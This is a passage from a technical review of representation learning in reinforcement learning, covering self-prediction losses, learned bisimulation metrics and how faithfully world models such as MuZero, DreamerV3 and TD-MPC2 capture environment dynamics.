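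| EfficientZero | values, rewards, next representation | stopped gradient |
| OFENet | values, next observation | none |

SPR has no reward loss, and by a theorem of Ni and colleagues it doesn't need one. If a representation z predicts both optimal Q-values and its own successor z′, the reward follows by subtraction:

R̄(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[ max_{a′} Q(z′,a′) ]

In the corridor, a forward step at distance two has a Q-value of 0.9 and leads to a state with a value of 1, so the reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. At distance one, the Q-value is 1 and nothing follows, so the reward is 1. The theorem may explain why the transition loss alone was enough in the Atari experiments, where C51 supplied the values.

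On this basis, Ni and colleagues built an agent with one loss for values and one for the next representation. On most of the simulated robot tasks, none of which used pixels, it learned faster than the same agent without the second loss. They also added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation, redrawn at every step. As they added more, an agent that predicted the next observation got worse much faster than one that predicted the next representation. The agent with only a value loss did worse than either, which surprised them because it didn't have to predict the random numbers.

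Like the bisimulation bound, the DeepMDP condition limits what an encoder can discard but doesn't require it to discard anything. An encoder that keeps enough information to predict every future observation also satisfies the condition, so meeting it doesn't show that an agent has discarded anything.

### Predictable but irrelevant features

Self-prediction can even favour an irrelevant feature if it is predictable. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed a close relative of the transition loss, which maximizes

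I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

where Z and Z′ are the present and next representations, A is the action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term rewards varied representations and so rules out collapse. The second penalizes unpredictable ones.

If half the episodes have red walls and half have blue, storing the colour raises the first term by one bit. It adds nothing to the second, because the colour never changes within an episode. The objective therefore rises by one bit, even though colour has no effect on reward. If the colour changes at random at every step, storing it adds one bit to each term, and the objective stays the same. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a representation that maximizes this objective keeps enough information for optimal behaviour under any reward function, which is also why it keeps so much that a particular task doesn't need.

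Tang and colleagues reach a similar result for the transition loss itself. If transitions are equally likely in both directions and some other idealized conditions hold, training moves the features towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size, though it can get stuck before reaching them. The largest eigenvalues belong to patterns that persist, so, as with temporal-difference learning, a background that stays the same is harder to remove than one that flickers. *R2R2*, a 2026 training method, builds on Tang and colleagues' result.

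Experiments with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) agree with this. These networks learn by predicting their next representation, typically without reward, and use an extra loss to prevent collapse. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) collects several such results. Sobal and colleagues (2022) found that a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background was redrawn at every step than when it stayed fixed. Karmann and colleagues (2026) found that a JEPA trained on Pong kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. Pendharkar (2026) found that a JEPA almost entirely dropped a randomly changing cue that determined which action earned a reward. DeepMDP's reward loss should preserve such a cue, but it does nothing to remove a fixed background that takes up space in the representation.

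Levy and colleagues add that features should be judged together, by how well the whole set predicts its own future values. An unpredictable traffic light may be worth keeping if it helps predict the traffic. They tested this with a red or green light next to two images, one of which was replaced at each step. The light's colour was random, but the more often it determined which image would change, the more accurately a probe could read it from the representation. Their representations had only three numbers, so keeping one feature left less room for others.

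Reconstructing pixels avoids collapse, since a constant representation can't reproduce different images, but it is less selective. An encoder trained to reconstruct the present image has to keep the wall colour even if it flickers at random. The error is summed over pixels, so a large wall contributes more to it than a small, distant door. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reports that with distractors, reconstruction can make training diverge so badly that the agent learns nothing, but that it can help prevent collapse when rewards are rare. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) finds reconstruction effective when there is little distraction, and proposes predicting only the parts of the image that matter for the task, though someone has to identify those parts.

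In the original Atari experiments, Gelada and colleagues found that C51 scored higher with the self-predictive transition loss than with a loss for reconstructing the present image or predicting the next one. But in the grid worlds of Ni and colleagues, which had rare rewards and clean observations, predicting the next observation worked best. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found a self-prediction loss crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Some recent agents use both kinds of prediction, such as the one in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), which predicts the next representation and the next image.

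## Do learned bisimulation metrics filter out what does not matter?

DeepMDP's losses don't require an encoder to represent a red corridor and a blue one identically. A more direct approach is to compare states in pairs and train the encoder to place each pair as far apart as a bisimulation metric does. In theory, this removes wall colour from the representation, because states that differ only in colour are at distance zero. In practice, these encoders filter out some irrelevant detail, but most of the benefit seems to come from other parts of their training.

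### Matching distances to a target

The best-known method of this kind is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. It approximates the on-policy metric, which averages over the agent's own actions, because a maximum over all actions is impractical for a robot with continuous controls. Each update has four steps:

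1. Draw two stored moments of past play, i and j, each with an observation, an action and a reward.
2. Encode the observations as z_i and z_j, and use a learned transition model P̂ to predict a normal distribution over each next representation.
3. Compute the target distance |r_i − r_j| + γ W₂( P̂(z_i,a_i), P̂(z_j,a_j) ).
4. Adjust the encoder to shrink the squared difference between ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ and the target, while holding the target fixed.

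Here ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between components. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for normal distributions whose components are independent: √(‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²), where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The agent's value loss and the two DeepMDP losses train the same encoder.

Suppose the corridor encoder stores wall colour as 0 or 10, and the agent steps forward from a red state and a blue state, each two steps from the exit. Both rewards are 0. The colour doesn't change, so an accurate transition model predicts next representations that are still 10 apart. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is 9. Once the encoder reaches it, the next target is 8.1, and each further round multiplies the distance by 0.9 again. The distance falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds, or after 459 if γ = 0.99. The metric loss therefore removes a constant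 background slowly, and other losses can counteract it in the meantime.

MICo, from Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), does without the transition model. Its target is |r_i − r_j| plus γ times the distance between the two next observations that the agent actually received, as measured by a slow copy of the encoder. This amounts to pairing possible next states at random, whereas the Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest pairing. As a result, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. If a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and A and B are 1 apart, two independent draws differ half the time. With γ = 0.9 the state's distance from itself is then at least 0.45. MICo allows for this by measuring distance as

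U = (‖z_i‖² + ‖z_j‖²)/2 + βθ

where θ is the angle between the two representations and β is a constant. The lengths can absorb the distance of each state from itself.

SimSR (Zang, Li and Wang, 2022) instead measures the distance between two representations as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the distance from a representation to itself is always zero. It samples the next representations from a learned transition model. The cosine distance can't exceed 2, whereas bisimulation distances can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. SimSR's encoder therefore can't reproduce the metric on many tasks, however well it is trained.

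The original evidence for these methods came mainly from simulated robots moving in front of greyscale videos. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers trained an agent on some videos, tested it on others, and compared its total reward with that of other agents. For direct evidence about the representation, researchers mostly used t-SNE maps to check whether states that differed only in background lay close together. DBC and its successors did well on the reward tests, but a 2021 comparison, *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, found that a simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC.

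### How the training can fail

If every sampled reward is the same, an encoder can bring the metric loss to zero by giving all states the same representation. In the corridor, the agent receives only zero rewards until it finds the exit. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* points out that DBC is especially prone to this collapse when rewards are rare, because the encoder trains while the agent is still exploring. Two states that differ only in distant rewards look equivalent until the agent has collected those rewards. If the encoder has already given both states the same representation, the policy can't treat them differently.

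The opposite failure is for distances to grow without limit. If the transition model moves two representations k times as far apart, their target distance is at least γk times their present distance. With γ = 0.99, k = 1.02 is enough to make the target larger than the present distance, and each update then raises the next target. DeepMDP's guarantees hold only if k stays below 1/γ, which rules this out, but DBC doesn't enforce such a limit. The proofs that a unique bisimulation metric exists don't cover DBC's loss, because it uses W₂ instead of W₁, measures present and next distances differently, and relies on learned transitions.

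*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proposes capping the length of each representation at half the largest distance the rewards allow. To prevent collapse, it adds a reward for transitions that the model predicts badly and a loss for predicting the action from two successive representations. Both provide a training signal even when the task gives no reward. With these changes, agents solved control tasks with distractors where earlier methods had failed.

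DBC, MICo and SimSR all approximate distances for the current policy, but they compute their targets from stored experience, much of it from older policies. They also compare single sampled rewards, whereas the on-policy metric compares average rewards. For example, if a policy is equally likely to choose an action with reward 0 or one with reward 1, the reward part of the target distance between a state and itself averages 0.5 instead of 0.

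RAP, a method by Chen and Pan (2022), corrects for this by subtracting the variance of each reward:

√( E|r_i − r_j|² − Var(r_i) − Var(r_j) )

In this example it gives √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, as it should.

### A test with 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues set out to measure whether these encoders filter noise, and which part of the training is responsible. They describe irrelevant noise with an exogenous block MDP, in which the underlying situation has a task-relevant part s and a noise part ξ that change separately:

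p(s′,ξ′|s,ξ,a) = p(s′|s,a) p(ξ′|ξ)

The reward depends only on s and the action. Each observation can come from only one combination of s and ξ, so a perfect encoder could recover s. In the corridor, s is the distance to the exit and ξ is the colour. The tests therefore cover distractors but not surface features that predict reward during training.

The researchers compared seven methods on simulated robots. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy and Q-values on a shared encoder. They built the other six on it: DeepMDP, DBC, DBC with capped representations, MICo, RAP and SimSR. In 230 of the 370 task configurations, the agent received a list of numbers such as joint angles, with random numbers added. In the other 140, it received images, most of them with an altered background, such as a photograph, a video or random pixels.

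To measure filtering, Luo and colleagues defined a denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same s but independently drawn noise. Neg is the average distance between the representations of two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. The factor is 1 if noise has no effect on the representation and 0 if changing only the noise changes the representation as much as changing the whole observation.

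For example, an encoder might store two numbers, one tenth of the distance to the exit and the wall colour coded as 0 or 10. If all twenty corridor states are equally common, Pos is 5 and Neg is about 5.17, so the denoising factor is only 0.02. If colour is coded as 0 or 0.1 instead, Pos is 0.05 and Neg is about 0.34, so the factor rises to 0.75, and it reaches 1 if the encoder doesn't store colour at all.

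### Normalization and self-prediction

The table gives average scores on six tasks in which the agent received 32 extra random numbers with a standard deviation of 8. The maximum score is 1,000. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each representation so that their average and spread stay roughly constant.

| Method | Score without layer normalization | Score with layer normalization | Update time (SAC = 1) |
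|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 | 1.00 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 | 1.42 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 | 1.76 |
| DBC with cap | 520 | 570 | 1.95 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 | 1.39 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 | 2.08 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 | 1.68 |

Without layer normalization, SimSR scores far higher than the other methods, but it already rescales every representation to length 1, so its lead is weak evidence for metric learning. Once the other methods had layer normalization too, DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, matched SimSR. On one difficult task, turning an object with a simulated finger, layer normalization raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926. SimSR also has a self-prediction loss, and its performance dropped when Luo and colleagues removed that loss.

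SimSR did best on most of the 20 tasks with numerical observations, and RAP did best on most of the 14 with images. But RAP's lead is poor evidence for metric learning, because its published settings set β, the weight of the angle in its distance, to 0.000001, which according to Luo and colleagues almost disables metric learning. RAP also used a larger representation and a different learning rate from most other methods. Plain SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines on both kinds of task, and DBC was consistently the worst.

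The comparison also weakens the original evidence for these methods. SAC and DeepMDP did almost as well with greyscale videos behind the robot as with a clean background, so high rewards on this popular test don't require a special noise-filtering method. Random pixels were the hardest background. When the researchers trained agents with one still image behind the robot and tested them with another, every method struggled, probably because the training background never varied.

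A harder numerical test multiplied a vector of task-relevant numbers and noise by a fixed random matrix, so that each input number mixed the two, although an encoder could still undo the mixture. All seven methods lost much of their score as the noise grew, even with layer normalization, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

Some settings may have disadvantaged the metric methods. The researchers applied settings tuned for images to the numerical tasks as well, and changed MICo's reward scale and network size to match the other methods. They also left out the extra reward and the action-prediction loss from the capped version of DBC. The results are therefore better evidence about the metric losses than about the complete published methods.

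### Training an encoder on the metric alone

In an ordinary agent, several losses train the encoder at once, and the agent's policy determines which observations it receives. To separate the effect of the metric, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent collect the data and trained a second encoder on the same data without letting it influence the agent's actions. They trained this encoder with only a metric loss in some runs, and in others with only the value loss, the self-prediction loss, or self-prediction together with reward prediction. Methods that needed a transition model had one, but its loss couldn't change the encoder.

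On the six tasks with numerical observations, encoders trained only on a metric loss filtered out some of the noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Layer normalization improved the self-prediction encoders substantially and the metric encoders modestly. Adding a metric loss to the self-prediction loss generally didn't improve the denoising factor. MICo's factor stayed low, which is expected because its distance between two observations of the same situation can be positive.

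This is the strongest evidence that the metric loss contributes little, because the comparison holds the agent and its data fixed. But the noise in these tests was new at every step, and self-prediction removes such noise more easily than it removes a constant background. A metric loss should have an advantage with a constant background, since its targets shrink the background's effect over time.

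### Noise that persists

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) tested DBC on noise that persists from one step to the next. The researchers used DBC's original code to train an agent to reach a goal in a two-dimensional maze. The agent received its position and five random numbers that affected neither its movement nor its reward. The researchers then measured how much the representation varied when they changed the position and when they changed the noise.

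Noise that was new at every step changed the representation much less than position did, but noise that was correlated over time had a considerably larger effect. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute this to the transition model. If present noise helps to predict future noise, two observations with the same position but different noise have different predicted futures, so the target distance between them is positive and the encoder learns to represent them differently. As evidence, they show that the transition model's predictions also varied with the noise, and that this variation followed a similar course during training.

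The metric loss removes noise more slowly when the noise persists from one step to the next. Suppose two representations differ only in noise and are a distance D apart, and a fraction ρ of each noise value carries over to the next step. If the transition model is accurate, the target distance is γρD. This is zero for noise that is new at every step, but with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95 it is 0.94D, so each round removes only 6 percent of the distance. The metric loss would still remove the noise eventually if it acted alone.

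DBC trains its encoder on both the metric loss and a self-prediction loss, which can favour features that persist. The transition model takes the representation as its input, so its predictions would vary with the noise whichever loss had put it there. The experiment therefore shows that persistent noise gets into DBC's representation, but not which loss is responsible. Repeating the experiment with an encoder trained only on the metric loss would help identify it.

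Bastankhah and colleagues also changed the reward so that it depended only on the agent's horizontal position. DBC's representation then became much less sensitive to vertical position. They present this as a limitation, because a later task might need vertical position. The result is also evidence that the representation reflects reward and doesn't simply copy the observation.

Their own alternative trains an agent to maximize its influence over future states, without reward. Across three environments, the agent's representations varied at least about 1,000 times as much with relevant features as with noise, even though the noise was correlated over time. But they define a feature as irrelevant if the agent can't control it and it doesn't affect what the agent can control. A goal marker placed randomly in each episode therefore counts as irrelevant, although the agent needs it to earn reward.

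### Newer versions

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 revision of the metric averages the absolute differences between sampled rewards. RAP subtracts the extra distance that random sampling creates, treating it as an error, while the revised metric includes it to keep more states apart. The revised method also compares state-action pairs and replaces the fixed weights on reward and future with 1 − c and c, where c changes during training.

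They tested the revision on nine image-based robot tasks by adding it to DrQ-v2, an agent that trains on randomly shifted copies of each image. The original MICo and SimSR losses made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo loss improved it on eight, and the revised SimSR loss improved it on all nine. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a small target, DrQ-v2 scored 572 on its own, 307 with the original MICo loss and 963 with the revised one.

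These results show that a metric loss can help an agent learn, but they come from only three seeds per task. They don't show that the encoder filters out distractors, because the images had their ordinary backgrounds. The learned weight, c, also makes the results harder to interpret. Training adjusts both the encoder and c to reduce the gap between the encoder's distances and their targets, so the definition of the distance changes to fit the encoder too. In some tasks with SimSR, c fell from its initial value of 0.5. With so little weight on the future, the usual bound on differences in value no longer applies.

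*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) drops rewards from the target. It trains a small bisimulation encoder on top of a pretrained vision network and uses it to plan towards a goal image. In a maze task, a comparable planner without the encoder had a success rate of 80 percent with the original background, which fell by an average of 21.5 percent when the background changed or moving distractors were added. With the encoder, the success rate was 78 percent with the original background and rose by an average of 3.1 percent under the same changes. In an object-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the success rate fell by an average of 47.6 percent without the encoder and 7.8 percent with it, although the planner without it did better on the original background (48 against 36 percent).

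Without rewards, an exact bisimulation metric is zero everywhere, so this method needs another loss to prevent collapse. That loss keeps the representation varied, except along the direction in which it varies most. In the pretrained vision networks, this direction mostly reflects the background. The filtering therefore depends partly on what the designers knew about those networks. If a network doesn't separate the background this way, Toso and colleagues expect the bisimulation loss alone to only partly reduce the background's influence.

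*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIBES, which trains an encoder without computing pairwise distances. The encoder's representation is trained to predict the reward and, when combined with an action, to predict the next representation as well as the full history of observations does. An adversary network makes predictions from the full history. If it predicts better than the model that has only the representation, the encoder has lost useful information.

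An encoder that stores the whole history would also satisfy this objective. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to discard distractors comes from the encoder's limited capacity. Its average output always has length 1, and each number in the output carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which limits how much detail the encoder can store.

The researchers tested VIBES on six robot tasks with video backgrounds, changing body colours and a moving camera. It averaged 701, compared with 599 for HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method, and 68 for DBC, the lowest score of all the methods. DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images, averaged 277. VIBES still scored 606 without its adversary, but only 417 when they replaced its objective with image reconstruction.

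Freed and colleagues also tested what the representation groups together. In two robot-arm tasks, each episode had one of 88 indoor scenes as its background. For each image, they found the five nearest representations from other episodes and measured what percentage had the same scene. For an encoder that ignored the background, this would be about 1.1 percent. For VIBES it was 8.0 percent on one task and 5.6 percent on the other, compared with about 41 percent on both for DreamerV3. VIBES had removed most of the background's influence, but not all of it. DreamerV3 still scored slightly higher on both tasks, although the difference was not significant and it had about three times as many parameters. A representation can therefore group states largely by background and still support a good policy.

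### Exact metrics and trained encoders

The exact bisimulation metric filters out all the noise in an exogenous block MDP. The proof starts with a distance of zero between all observations and applies the metric's formula repeatedly. A red and a blue observation equally far from the exit give the same reward for every action. Colour doesn't affect movement, so a transport plan can pair each possible next observation with one equally far from the exit. These pairs were at distance zero in the previous round, so the average distance under this plan is zero, and the red and blue observations stay at distance zero in every round.

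This guarantee applies to the metric that takes a maximum over all actions. The on-policy metric that DBC approximates has it only if the policy ignores the noise, and Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy may depend on the noise. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while another gives 0 now and 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9 the two are equally good, so an optimal policy could take the first when the walls are red and the second when they are blue. The on-policy distance between the red and blue versions of the same state is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so an encoder that matched this metric perfectly would have to represent the colour.

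Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When Albers and colleagues gave a network with only ten hidden units the exact distances for a tiny task, its activations matched them almost perfectly. Agents that learn from images have to estimate the distances from samples while their encoder, policy and often transition model are still changing. Training with a bisimulation loss is therefore weak evidence that the encoder ignores a particular distractor, and researchers need to measure whether it does.

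A high denoising factor would show that an encoder ignores the noise, but not that the distances between its representations follow the bisimulation metric. An encoder that stored only the value of each corridor state would also have a denoising factor of 1.

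## Do learned world models capture the environment's dynamics?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment, or the agent's representation of it, changes under actions. DeepMDP and DBC train one mainly to improve the encoder. Other agents use theirs to plan, by simulating sequences of actions and picking one with a good predicted outcome. Several successful agents plan with models whose predictions become inaccurate within a few steps, even though planning would seem to require an accurate model of the environment.

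### Three training targets

A world model's training targets partly determine what information it retains. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct each observation and predict reward, and it trains its policy on experience that its world model generates. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not images. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without a simulator of the rules.

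A third group of models predicts the next representation, using a self-prediction loss. TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, combines this loss with predictions of reward and value. LeWM, a JEPA, learns without reward.

In the corridor, DreamerV3's decoder would need the wall colour to redraw the picture, while MuZero's loss would not encourage storing it. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges world models along a spectrum from those that preserve the observation to those that keep only what the task requires. Kim argues that neither end is better in general. A representation may predict future observations well but lack a distinction that affects reward, or it may support good decisions without enough detail to redraw the scene.

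### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model may leave out. Planning methods based on value repeatedly apply the Bellman operator, which takes a function v that assigns a number to each state and looks one step ahead under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ]

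where A is the policy's action and S′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they yield the same T_π v for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a model of the corridor predicts every reward and distance correctly but swaps the wall colour at each step. For example, it predicts that stepping forward from a red state three steps from the exit leads to a blue state two steps away. The model is wrong about every transition that stays in the corridor. But a state's value doesn't depend on colour, so for value functions the model is equivalent to the true one, and planning with either gives the same result.

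The set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions. If the rewards are known, the number of free parameters left in the transition model is at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

for |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions. This reaches zero, leaving only the true model, when m = |A| and k = |S|. The corridor has 20 states, so pinning down its transitions this way takes 20 independent functions. Functions that ignore colour can supply at most ten, so they never determine the colour of the next state.

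A small model can benefit from leaving out some of the environment's dynamics. Grimm and colleagues tested models of limited capacity in a four-room grid and a ball-catching game. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when capacity was most limited.

Like DeepMDP's losses, value equivalence doesn't stop an encoder from storing red and blue states far apart.

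### How accurate is MuZero's model?

MuZero's encoder turns an observation into a representation. A dynamics network takes a representation and an action and returns a reward and the next representation. A prediction network estimates the value and suggests actions. In training, MuZero runs the dynamics network forward for several steps and compares the predicted rewards, values and actions with targets from real play and its own search. The loss does not compare the predicted representation with the encoding of the real next observation.

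*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of this loss as a way of learning a value-equivalent model. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether trained agents learn such a model. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They then gave each model a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with that from the real environment.

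For actions that MuZero would choose, the model's prediction error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the five or ten steps that training had covered. The error was larger for sequences MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policy that the same agent learned later. Planning with such a model is unlikely to find the better policy, because the model doesn't predict that it is better.

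MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and evaluated actions using only rewards from simulated play, planning failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole task it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. The guidance therefore seems to keep the search close to actions for which the model is accurate. Even for predicting reward, the model is reliable mainly when behaviour is close to the agent's own.

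*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's representations back into images. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate and stayed recognisable after many predicted steps. In three Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished, and the images became much worse once the predictions went beyond the five steps used in training.

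In Breakout, the ball was often missing even from the decoded image of the current screen, but the agent scored about 359, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The decoder probably omitted the ball because it covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction loss. An object's absence from a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks it. The decoded images also can't show what an ordinary MuZero agent represents, because the reconstruction loss trained the encoder as well as the decoder, which pushed the encoder to store visual detail.

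Guei and colleagues also examined why MuZero plays well despite these errors. Its search averages many value estimates. In Go, single estimates became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, but averages over 15 or 30 successive steps had much smaller errors, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, the errors stayed within a limited range. Averaging does not fully compensate for the errors, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations per move.

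### Ball positions in IRIS and DIAMOND

Models that predict whole images have to represent the objects in those images in some form. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such models on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next image's symbols with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, starting from noise and gradually removing it.

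Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The table shows the best layer's score for Breakout.

| Probe trained on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
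| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score add little evidence, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The results for the ball are more informative, because a linear probe can't find it in the pixels. The models have therefore made its position much easier to read. In Pong, which has no bricks, R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models.

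These results concern the present state, not its dynamics. In IRIS, a probe on the part that compresses the image predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, and probing the transformer, which makes the model's predictions, raised this by only 0.02. Each probe used a single frame to predict positions, and none predicted the ball's speed or direction.

Zhang also intervened on IRIS by adding multiples of a probe's weight vector to the activations. Larger multiples changed more of the predicted symbols, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. But the experiment measured only the size of the change. As in the Sokoban experiments, a large disturbance can have an effect regardless of what it encodes. The evidence would be stronger if moving the activations along the "ball further right" direction made the predicted ball appear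 further right.

### Faithful models and rollouts

The most direct test of learned dynamics comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions, once it has seen enough observations to infer the state:

1. Applying the learned dynamics f̂ to the present representation and action gives the representation of the real next observation: f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.
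2. Two situations have the same representation only if the underlying states are the same.

They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC). A rollout starts from the encoded first observation and applies the learned dynamics H times, using recorded actions and no further observations. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation ẑ_H and the representation z_H that the encoder produces from the real observations, with more weight on components that vary more. A nearly collapsed representation could be easy to predict, so they also trained probes to check whether the representation contained positions and velocities.

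They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each model learned either from images or from the true state, a list of three to six numbers. The table gives the CartPole results, with LRC in percent.

| Model | LRC at 10 steps, true state | LRC at 30 steps, true state | Reward, true state | LRC at 10 steps, images |
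|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 | 63.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 | 29.6 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 | 96.7 |

With images, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards even though their rollouts soon drifted from the real trajectory. LeWM's rollouts, by contrast, were accurate at 10 steps, but its reward was only 151. LeWM learns no policy or values, so it has to plan the whole swing-up inside its model, and the swing-up takes far more than 10 steps.

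According to the abstract, none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This is more accurate for the image-based models than for the others. LeWM's rollouts from the true state were almost perfect on CartPole, and it solved the task by planning with them.

The rollouts in these tests followed random actions, which might have taken the models into unfamiliar situations. But when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used data from each model's own controller, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM with images on Reacher.

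Learning dynamics from images is hard partly because a single frame doesn't show velocity. When the researchers gave the image-based TD-MPC2 the true velocities, its LRC at 10 steps on CartPole rose from 29.6 to 80.8 percent, but its reward hardly changed. The nonlinear relation between state and observation also matters. LeWM failed at CartPole when the researchers scrambled the true state with a fixed, invertible two-layer function, which loses no information.

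### Planning without the task heads

TD-MPC2 may succeed with poor rollouts because its controller plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything after that. It also has a policy network that suggests actions.

To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the heads, the parts that predict reward, value and actions, and planned with the dynamics alone. A probe translated each predicted representation into a physical state, and the planner chose the actions that kept this state closest to the goal. Without a value estimate, the planner had to look much further ahead, up to 75 steps.

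Models trained on the true state matched the full controller's reward on both swing-up tasks, about 900 out of 1,000. Models trained on images reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough to reach about 950 with either input. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that the heads compensate for poor dynamics, because the same planner worked well with the better models. However, the probe could explain some of the drop, because it was trained on encoded observations and may be inaccurate on predicted representations that have drifted from them.

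The researchers also examined a single large TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks from true-state inputs. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.56). On several walking tasks, the model earned nearly the highest possible reward but had an LRC close to zero. LRC was generally lower for bodies with more state variables.

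This correlation shows that reward is a poor guide to the accuracy of long rollouts, but it doesn't show that accurate dynamics are useless. The tasks differ in difficulty and in how quickly small errors grow, so accuracy might still help within each task. The rollouts are also thirty steps long, ten times TD-MPC2's normal planning horizon.

### Memorization and interventions on a pendulum

A world model could also make good short predictions by memorizing similar past trajectories. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovered or Memorized?* with 35 TD-MPC2 models trained on the pendulum task under seven settings. Each model's input was 32 numbers that a fixed random network computed from the three state variables. For comparison, a "memorizer" looked up the most similar stored observation and returned what had followed it.

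The researchers scored each predicted trajectory so that a perfect prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no movement gets 0. At 10 steps, the standard models averaged 0.58 and the memorizer 0.28, and the difference was significant in six of the seven settings. At 25 steps, the predictions were not significantly better than predicting no movement in any setting. The score allows a predicted trajectory to run faster or slower than the real one, so the 10-step result doesn't show that the models predicted the timing correctly.

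Francisco and colleagues then changed part of the representation to match a different physical state and compared the model's response with a simulator's. A model that didn't respond at all would have a relative error of 1. The standard models' average error was 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25, so at 10 and 25 steps they were less accurate on average than a model that didn't respond.

These results look much worse than those of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, whose TD-MPC2 models trained on true states were accurate enough to swing up the pendulum by planning alone. The random network may explain part of the gap, since scrambled inputs also impaired the models in the CartPole experiment. The intervention test was also demanding because it used pendulum speeds beyond those in the training data, and because the model's predictions were decoded with a linear map, which could miss dynamics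 encoded nonlinearly.

### What an unfaithful model can still track

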